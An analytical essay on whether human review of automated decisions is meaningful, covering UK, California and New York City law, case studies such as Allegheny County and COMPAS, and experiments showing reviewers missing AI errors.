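The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". This puts regulators' earlier advice about token reviewers into statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

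At the same time, Parliament made it easier to leave humans out of decisions. Organisations can now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people without relying on a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent. They still need a lawful basis for using the data, and tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must also tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO described the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that the change would remove an existing right for every decision that didn't use sensitive data.

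The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that set what does or doesn't count in particular cases. A future government could use them to make the test stricter or to accept fairly light involvement.

The same section sets a looser test for the intelligence services. The restrictions on entirely automated decisions do not apply if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the decision. An officer who can reject decisions but never does would appear to meet this test, although the same conduct could fail the test that applies to a bank.

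For everyone else, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer has to do. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
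- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, so an employer that wants to stay outside the rules on automated decisions in effect needs a human to review all of them. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data doesn't count as involvement, and the human has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision. Organisations should keep a record of what the human did.

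The criteria cover the reviewer's powers, knowledge and conduct, but not their results. A well-trained reviewer who reads every file but misses most of the errors could still meet the criteria. Leaving out results may be reasonable in a test of who made a decision, since officials who decide without a computer also make mistakes. But meeting the criteria would be a poor reason to assume that the decisions are accurate.

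Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer of 2026. A formal code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The code was still forthcoming in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) summarises a report from that month, in which the ICO repeated its position that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

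### What British employers thought they were doing

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at scores on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage. The regulator concluded that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on the high scorers, and they often seemed to approve the rejection of low scorers without examining the applications, or did not intervene at all.

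Binns and Veale had anticipated this problem. In the same recruitment round, a person may carefully assess a successful candidate but reject an unsuccessful one by simply clicking to accept a score. The ICO addresses this by applying the test to each candidate. If a manager weighs up the "green" applications and rejects the "red" ones after a glance, the red candidates have received solely automated decisions.

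The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. It concludes that "many" employers are "likely" making solely automated decisions, but gives no exact count. Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than the rest. The findings don't show that anyone added a manager to get around the law, but they do show that employers can be wrong about their own processes. This is a serious weakness if the employer's opinion determines whether candidates receive a notice.

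The ICO says employers must either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. In *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), Technology's Legal Edge expects many employers to do the latter, because meaningful involvement in every decision will often be impractical when they receive many applications.

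### California's two tests

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology define human involvement. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare.

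A business avoids these duties if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business has to notify people before using the technology, explain its use to them on request, and in some cases let them opt out. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part, so whether the rules apply now depends much more on what the human does.

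SB 947, a separate California measure on firing and discipline, distinguishes two levels of reliance on automated systems. It bars employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), it also adds duties when an employer relies *primarily* on one. In those cases a human must review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Workers also gain the right to know that the employer used AI and to ask for the data behind the decision.

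This reduces the reward for adding a nominal human. Under a literal reading of Article 22, adding such a person could take an employer from regulated to unregulated. Under SB 947, the employer would move from a prohibited practice to a regulated one and would still owe the worker a review. Much will depend on how courts interpret "primarily" and "corroborate". If a manager can corroborate a poor performance score by reading the same score on another screen, the second level will add very little.

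SB 947 is narrower than McNerney's earlier bill, SB 7, which also covered hiring and promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it required businesses using even "the most innocuous tools" to give notice and that its restrictions were too broad. The legislature approved SB 947 in 2026, and Newsom appears to have signed it on 30 September.

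### New York City and the missing notices

New York City has regulated hiring algorithms since 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups.

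The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgment. A company that gives the score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it owes candidates no audit.

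For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

Audits were missing for more than 95% of the employers, but a missing audit could mean either that an employer had broken the law or that the law didn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues therefore called the result "null compliance." Some employers may not have used such tools at all. Others may have decided that their managers' involvement put them outside the law, and an outsider could not tell whether they were right.

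The city's enforcement agency has also had trouble telling the difference. It checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### One hiring tool in two cities

Suppose an employer uses the same tool to fill jobs in Dublin, under the EU's GDPR, and in Manchester, under the UK's version. In each city 1,000 people apply, and the tool marks 150 green, 250 amber and 600 red. A manager rejects all the red candidates. The numbers are invented, but the colours and the manager's behaviour come from an ICO case study.

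| How the employer rejects red candidates | Dublin | Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| The tool sends the rejections by itself | The employer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify this. Candidates have Article 22 rights. | The employer needs none of those justifications unless it uses sensitive data. It owes candidates the UK safeguards. |
| A manager clicks "confirm" after a glance | Regulators' guidance leads to the same result as with no manager. The literal wording gives the employer an argument that Article 22 doesn't apply. | The result is the same as with no manager, because the involvement isn't meaningful. |
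| A manager reads each application and can change the result | Article 22 doesn't apply, unless the score itself counts as the decision. | The safeguards for solely automated decisions don't apply. |

In Dublin, the employer may struggle to justify using the tool without a manager. Consent is doubtful if candidates fear that refusing will lose them the job. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that automated shortlisting might be necessary for a contract when a business receives tens of thousands of applications, but an employer with 1,000 has a weaker case. The Dublin employer therefore has a strong reason to claim that a manager decides. If an outside company supplies the scores and the manager nearly always follows them, candidates can cite SCHUFA to argue that the scores are themselves automated decisions.

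The employer in Manchester can admit that the tool decides. If 3% of the 600 rejected candidates ask for a human review, and each review takes half an hour, the total is nine hours. Reading all 600 applications for five minutes each would take 50 hours. Under the British rules, admitting that the tool decides therefore takes less time than real review, which removes much of the reason to pretend that a person does.

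Clicking "confirm" for 600 candidates, at two seconds each, takes 20 minutes. This gives the employer no legal advantage in Manchester. But if the employer believes or claims that the clicks are human decisions, it won't send the notices, and the candidates won't know that they could have asked for a person to look at their applications.

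## What the assurance does for those who give it

A promise of human review can be useful to the organisation that makes it even if the reviewer never catches an error. It gives officials an answer to people who object to a machine making decisions, and it can make a controversial system easier to adopt. It also provides a person to blame if something goes wrong.

### What organisations promise

Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and shows call screeners a score from 1 to 20. When people worried that the score alone would determine whether a family was investigated, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) replied that supervisors could overrule it.

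The county also limited how the score is used. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the staff who investigate a family never see the score, so it shouldn't influence their judgment of whether a child is safe. The highest scores make an investigation the default, but staff can decline to open one. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that they followed this default 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. They therefore had real discretion, though the figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed with the tool.

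In another document, which Green quotes, the county claimed that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. This claim is about effects on families, and workers' freedom to disagree with the tool isn't enough to support it. An evaluation that found staff overriding many of the tool's errors supports it better.

The company Northpointe gave a similar assurance about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the chance that police will arrest a defendant within the next two years. Northpointe acknowledged that COMPAS can make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it.

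According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, which summarises a Washington Post report, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, planned in a July 2025 slide deck to use AI to delete half of all federal regulations, about 100,000 of them. The law professor Bridget Dooling writes in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that DOGE expected this to take only 7% of the usual human involvement. Lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed rule and each final rule.

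If a lawyer spent an hour on each of the 100,000 regulations, the review would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 lawyers working full-time for a year. But in the hour for each repeal, the lawyer might have to check the AI's reading of the statute, the reasons for the repeal and the agency's response to public comments.

| Assurance | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, quoted by Green: supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions" | Who can overrule the score | How many wrong scores they should catch |
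| Northpointe, quoted by Green: staff should "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate" | That staff may overrule the score | When overruling it is appropriate |
| DOGE, described by Dooling: lawyers will spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule | Who reviews the rule, and for how long | What they must check, and what happens if they need longer |

### Courts that relied on the judge's discretion

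Two state supreme courts have accepted similar reasoning about risk scores in criminal sentencing. In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana court noted that the scores were not intended to replace individual sentencing decisions and left their weight to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges". In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin court allowed judges to consult COMPAS as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Crootof and colleagues quote the court's description of COMPAS as "merely one tool available to a court", which a judge may accept in part and reject in part.

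The Wisconsin court also required the score to come with a list of concerns about COMPAS. Crootof and colleagues cite a later experiment which found that such warnings had only limited effects.

Green finds the Wisconsin ruling circular. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use scores if they may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway, since they can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

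The court's general rule is easier to defend than he allows, because a score can tip a close case without being the only reason for the sentence. But his objection does apply to the court's reason for upholding this sentence, which gives little guidance for cases where the score made a difference. Judges may not know whether a score changed their decision. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to put more weight on risk in simulated cases, and argues that people don't notice this happening.

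Green sees the ruling as an example of how promises of human oversight legitimise flawed tools. Officials and the public worry less about an algorithm's errors once they hear that a person can override it, so the agency using it comes under less pressure to fix or abandon it. The agency can also both praise and excuse the tool. Austria's public employment service, for example, promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

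Those two descriptions needn't conflict, since a tool can be more consistent than staff and still need checking. Green cites studies of how badly people judge algorithmic advice, but his further claim, that promises of oversight help bad tools survive, rests on individual cases. *Malenchik* and *Loomis* are good evidence that discretion can help win legal approval, because the courts gave it as a reason. But Green didn't compare agencies that offered human review with similar agencies that didn't, which would be needed to show that promises of oversight generally reduce scrutiny.

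### Words that suggest more involvement

Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the harm it does. They think humanwashing is easier because the word "loop" has two meanings. Someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants information but doesn't normally expect to act on it. In a control loop, the person's response changes what the machine does next.

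An official who receives a copy of every automated decision is in the loop in the first sense, but a member of the public may think the second is meant. Wilson and colleagues argue that AI decision systems lack a control loop's return path. When a bank refuses a loan, for instance, the outcome doesn't usually get back to every source of the applicant's data.

This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it doesn't show that human review fails. A second pharmacist who recounts prescriptions can be an effective control without any loop. And a system that queries an official several times and revises its answer each time has something like a return path.

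Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human helps train the system or make live decisions, what effect the human has, and what evidence there is for that effect. If a human in a live decision has no evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. That may be unfair to organisations that sincerely believe in their review but have never measured it, like the British employers who thought their hiring managers were making the decisions. Wilson and colleagues present an argument without new data, and they still plan to survey reviewers and observe them at work.

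Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser make a related distinction between apparent and actual human involvement. They call the misleading kind "skeuomorphic", after design features that imitate an older object, such as the shutter sound on a phone's camera. Crootof and colleagues quote their point that the human may be a real person but have no meaningful influence on the decision. For example, an applicant can talk to the clerk who reads out a computer's refusal, but the clerk cannot change it. Conversely, a reviewer may change decisions without applicants ever learning that the reviewer exists.

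The distinction is conceptual, but whether the appearance of a human makes people more accepting is an empirical question. Crootof and colleagues cite one study, from 2021, which found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate as AI became more involved. They infer from it that a human could make a decision seem more legitimate even if the reasons that person gives are wrong. But in the same study, it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or aggregated by a third party.

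### Someone to blame

A person who could do little to prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. M.C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names such a person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that this shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the technology.

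In August 2017, the US destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the print was so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong one was steering. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the system and install it on its destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

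Blame doesn't always stay with the operator. Boeing at first blamed the pilots when two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. US prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud conspiracy, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Accident histories like these can show that an operator was blamed when others were also responsible, but not how often this happens. Crootof and colleagues cite research showing that US judges regularly hold a human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, which suggests it isn't rare.

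Green gives the example of Detroit police, who wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

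The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that accountability begins with decisions about buying and deploying a system. Someone must have the power to suspend the system and must accept responsibility when it fails. A reviewer who can only reject one output at a time doesn't have that power.

### Reasons to keep a person who misses errors

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might have:

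- *Corrective:* fix factual errors, adapt a decision to individual circumstances, or counter bias.
- *Resilience:* take over or stop the system when it breaks down.
- *Justificatory:* give reasons for the decision.
- *Dignitary:* show respect for the person it affects.
- *Accountability:* answer for the result.
- *Stand-in:* show that someone has done something about the risks of automation.
- *Friction:* slow the process down.
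- *"Warm body":* keep a human job.
- *Interface:* help people use the system.

An official can explain a decision, treat the applicant with respect and accept responsibility without ever finding an error. A defendant may have good reason to want a human judge even if a machine would be slightly more accurate. But these roles have their own requirements, and an official who rubber-stamps decisions may not meet them either.

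The strong form of the argument from dignity is that a human decision is inherently more humane. Crootof and colleagues note that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky considers this view anachronistic. The weaker form is that a human matters because they can consider an applicant's circumstances or give the applicant a chance to contest the decision. A reviewer who never opens the file does neither, and probably shows the applicant little respect.

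To give honest reasons, a person needs to know why the system reached its conclusion, and with some AI systems even the designers can't explain it. The reviewer may then invent a plausible explanation. Dooling makes the stricter argument that US agencies breach their legal duty to explain their regulations if they outsource the writing, because writing is often how people discover problems in their own reasoning. Judges, for example, sometimes find that they can't write a convincing opinion for the view they started with. By this argument, DOGE's half-hour reviews would be inadequate even if every AI draft were correct.

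It is fair to hold a person accountable for a decision only if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without these, they become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a result they had little control over.

Even the corrective role can be more useful than Green suggests. He argues that an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that leaves out something essential to a decision. Crootof and colleagues give an example where this seems too strict. A system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment may reasonably assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. If a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the doctor can account for that. Programmers could add this exception, but they can't anticipate every relevant fact about every patient, and the estimate is still useful for most people.

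The list of roles also makes it easier to question a vague assurance. Allegheny County's claim about "adverse effects" depends on staff correcting mistakes, so the county couldn't defend it by arguing that human decisions are more dignified. An organisation that doesn't specify a role can switch between roles as objections come up. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, but they give no figures.

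### The MABA-MABA trap

A person given a suitable role may still be unable to carry it out alongside a machine. Crootof and colleagues warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". In an influential 1951 list for air traffic control, Paul Fitts assigned routine, repetitive work to machines and improvisation to people.

Such lists can be right about the strengths of people and machines, but a system that includes both won't necessarily have all of those strengths. A slow reviewer can cancel out the machine's speed, and a prejudiced one can make the results less consistent. The machine may also work too fast for the reviewer to consider context, which was the reason for including a human.

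The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how this can happen. Operators took actions that uncovered the reactor's core while responding to mechanical failures with faulty information. Their actions made the accident look at first like human error, but their instruments showed that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. People may be better than machines at handling the unexpected, but these operators couldn't use that ability well without knowing what was happening.

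Combining people and machines can also work well. For a time, teams of human and computer chess players beat both humans and computers playing alone. Crootof and colleagues therefore don't argue for or against having a human in the loop. They want regulators to decide what the person is there to do, and then to regulate the whole system, including its design, the reviewer's training and the organisation around them. They have good evidence from accidents and engineering research that badly designed combinations fail. But their explanation of why regulators keep choosing such combinations is partly a presumption about what regulators believe.

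### A promise that practitioners expect to relax

Many people who build AI systems see human review as a temporary stage. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April of that year, in fields including banking, defence, telecoms and government. Nearly all agreed that a human in the loop was the current default, and many expected to move towards a human on the loop.

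One participant's bank required a human in the loop for all its AI systems. A consultant on underwater vehicles for energy companies thought people should always be in the loop at the start, but companies could "incrementally release the human" as they gained confidence. A participant in defence explained that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, and predicted that the law would change rapidly in an active conflict.

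Bosch and colleagues chose participants for variety, so the interviews can't show how common these views are across the industry. The interviews were also mainly about using AI to develop software, where a company can often test the result before anyone relies on it. A benefits agency may not be able to do that. But the interviews give reason to ask how long an organisation's promise of human review will last. Practitioners also described pressure to relax the review, because the work of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

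An organisation can reasonably relax review if good tests show that the system rarely fails. The number of errors reviewers report is weaker evidence, as is their rate of agreement with the system, because both depend on how well the reviewers spot mistakes. If they report two errors in 1,000 decisions, the system may have made only two, or it may have made 40 and they missed 38. In the second case, the organisation would be relaxing review because its reviewers were bad at finding mistakes.

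The underwater-vehicle consultant had seen engineers extend a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating their controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its fail-safe.

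## Do reviewers notice the machine's errors?

To estimate how often reviewers notice errors, researchers have to know in advance which outputs are wrong, so they plant errors or use cases whose correct answers they already know.

Most of their experiments record participants' final answers, not when they became suspicious. A reviewer who rejects a wrong output by luck is counted as having noticed the error, while one who has doubts but accepts the output is not. Participants could usually change an answer on the spot, so the figures below combine noticing an error with correcting it when doing so was easy.

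### Missed problems and bad advice

People make two kinds of mistake with an automated aid. They make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem that the aid failed to report, and an *error of commission* when they follow its bad advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an aid of this kind. The details below come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the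 gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, and students without it missed 0.18, so they detected about 59% and 97% respectively, although the report's discussion gives the first figure as 65%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, so they rejected about 35% of it. Nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

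According to Aviation Today (2000), the gap between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the aided students responded correctly to more of the 100 events (89, compared with 84 for the unaided students) because the aid was usually right.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They knew that it made mistakes and had accurate gauges in front of them, but they still missed many of its errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching tended to make more errors of both kinds.

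Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain such results by where people direct their attention. When a machine handles one of a person's several tasks, the manual tasks usually get more of the person's attention. Skitka's students, for example, had to steer continuously. Checking the machine less often does no harm as long as it is right, so the person learns to check even less. This leads to errors of omission because the person isn't watching the gauge. It can also lead to errors of commission because a person may look at the right gauge without taking in the reading.

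Professional pilots behave similarly. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked airline pilots to describe decisions they had made in a simulator, the pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared.

Utah's claims staff work from AI-written summaries, so they are also exposed to errors of omission. Unlike Skitka's students, they have no gauge on the screen to check.

### Doctors and a failing AI

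*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a system gets steadily worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

Before the task, the researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They had edited its recommendations so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as another sign of a malfunction. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the other half answered first and could revise their answer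 after seeing it.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected 58% of its recommendations there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The participants could do better than this without the AI. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of those first answers didn't decline significantly across the blocks. In the last block, everyone whose first answer differed from the AI's was right, but some of them then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

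People can also reject a single error without realising that the system is broken. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

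However, the participants did not always follow the AI. In the first block they scored 81% with an AI that was 90% accurate, so they overruled between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one error.

Real systems may fail more gradually, or fail and recover. The blocks always came in the same order. The participants had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor with a patient in the room has more evidence against a wrong recommendation but also more to do.

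Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories, helped by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and even the most experienced only 46%.

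### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a fluent argument for its answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes people more likely to accept errors, but found no study that had tested the idea directly. Several trials do show what happens when doctors receive wrong advice from such a model.

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

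*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases in the group given some advice with planted errors and in 91% in the other group. The 76% includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the first group was right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Even that figure may overstate the doctors' ability to spot errors, because some of them may never have read the advice.

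Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors a language model made on its own rather than planted ones. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw the model's answer and the medical sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

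On 48 occasions the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer 31 times, or 65%. The sources made a large difference:

- When a doctor thought that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own in 8 of 23 cases (35%).
- When they thought that no source supported it, they kept their own in 23 of 25 (92%).

These groups are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random. The questions with convincing sources may also have been the harder ones.

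The 65% covers only cases in which the doctor's own answer was correct. The published counts imply that the doctor and the model were both wrong in another 44 cases, and that none of these ended in a correct answer. The final answer was therefore right in 31 of the 92 cases in which the model was wrong, or 34%. Some doctors may have recognised that the model was wrong without knowing the right answer. But the figure shows that a reviewer may be able to do little about an error on a question they would also have got wrong.

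Other studies report harmful switches as a share of all decisions, which makes the numbers look smaller. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With a language model's help, they changed 33 of their 800 readings (4.1%) from right to wrong. These errors usually occurred where the report was ambiguous or the deposit was on the border between two types. The 4.1% doesn't account for the many errors the model prevented, and it doesn't measure how often the doctors missed the model's errors, since the 800 readings include many where the model was right.

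### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Researchers plant many errors in experiments because they need enough of them to measure how reviewers respond. The doctors in Pakistan who were given bad advice got it in half their cases. A reviewer at work may see one error in 100 outputs, or fewer.

Bainbridge's point about how quickly people stop watching a quiet display applies here, but even a tireless reviewer would have trouble. Suppose a warning sign, such as an oddly worded reason, appears in a share *h* of wrong outputs and a share *k* of correct ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, the probability that an output with the sign is wrong is:

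**e·h / [e·h + (1 − e)·k]**

Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, an output with the sign has a 77% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 7%. The sign is still eight times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones, but more than nine in ten of the reviewer's suspicions will be false alarms. A reviewer who learns from this to ignore the sign is being reasonable, but will miss the errors it could have revealed.

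Reviewers also find errors less often as the error rate falls. If a proper check takes ten minutes and catches every error, a reviewer finds one about every half hour when 30% of outputs are wrong, and one about every 17 hours when 1% are. At the lower rate, they also get little practice in recognising the system's mistakes.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) reports from his own experiments that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

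People can miss even frequent errors, as Schlicker's participants did when the AI was wrong every time. They had started with a mostly accurate system and a reassuring statistic. Frequent errors are easier to notice if reviewers can find out which outputs were wrong, but many reviewers never find out.

Rare errors needn't cause much harm, either. In a trial of AI for examining lung tissue, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 10% of the AI's errors. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 90%, because they might have got some of those cases wrong without the AI. But the result is much better than the mammogram experiment's, and the error rate is closer to what a reviewer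 might meet at work.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Reviewers who commit to an answer before they see the machine's have something to compare it with. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021 found that steps like this can reduce overreliance. In the heart-sound trial, answering first didn't help. The two groups did about equally well overall, and in the last block those who answered first rejected only 52% of the wrong recommendations, against 65% in the other group. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group, the result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it does show that the step can't be relied on. An organisation might still want reviewers to answer first, because this records when they abandon a correct answer.

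Explanations should help if they give the reviewer a quick way to find a mistake. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. In the dermatology study, the cited sources seem to have both helped and harmed. Doctors who thought a source supported the model adopted its correct advice more often, but also gave up their own correct answers more often.

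Spatola cites research from Stanford University that helps explain this. Explanations reduced overreliance when following them took less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people had a reason to scrutinise the output. A citation meets the first condition only if the reviewer can quickly check that the source supports the answer and doesn't just cover the same subject.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested whether training helps. Students given the ordinary instructions followed, on average, 3.84 of six pieces of bad advice. Those taught about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, which raised the detection rate from 36% to 57%. Merely telling students that they must verify every recommendation had no reliable effect. None of the training reduced errors of omission, perhaps because it is easier to remember to check a message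 than to look for a problem when there is no message.

The doctors in Pakistan had far more training, yet planted errors still lowered their scores. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

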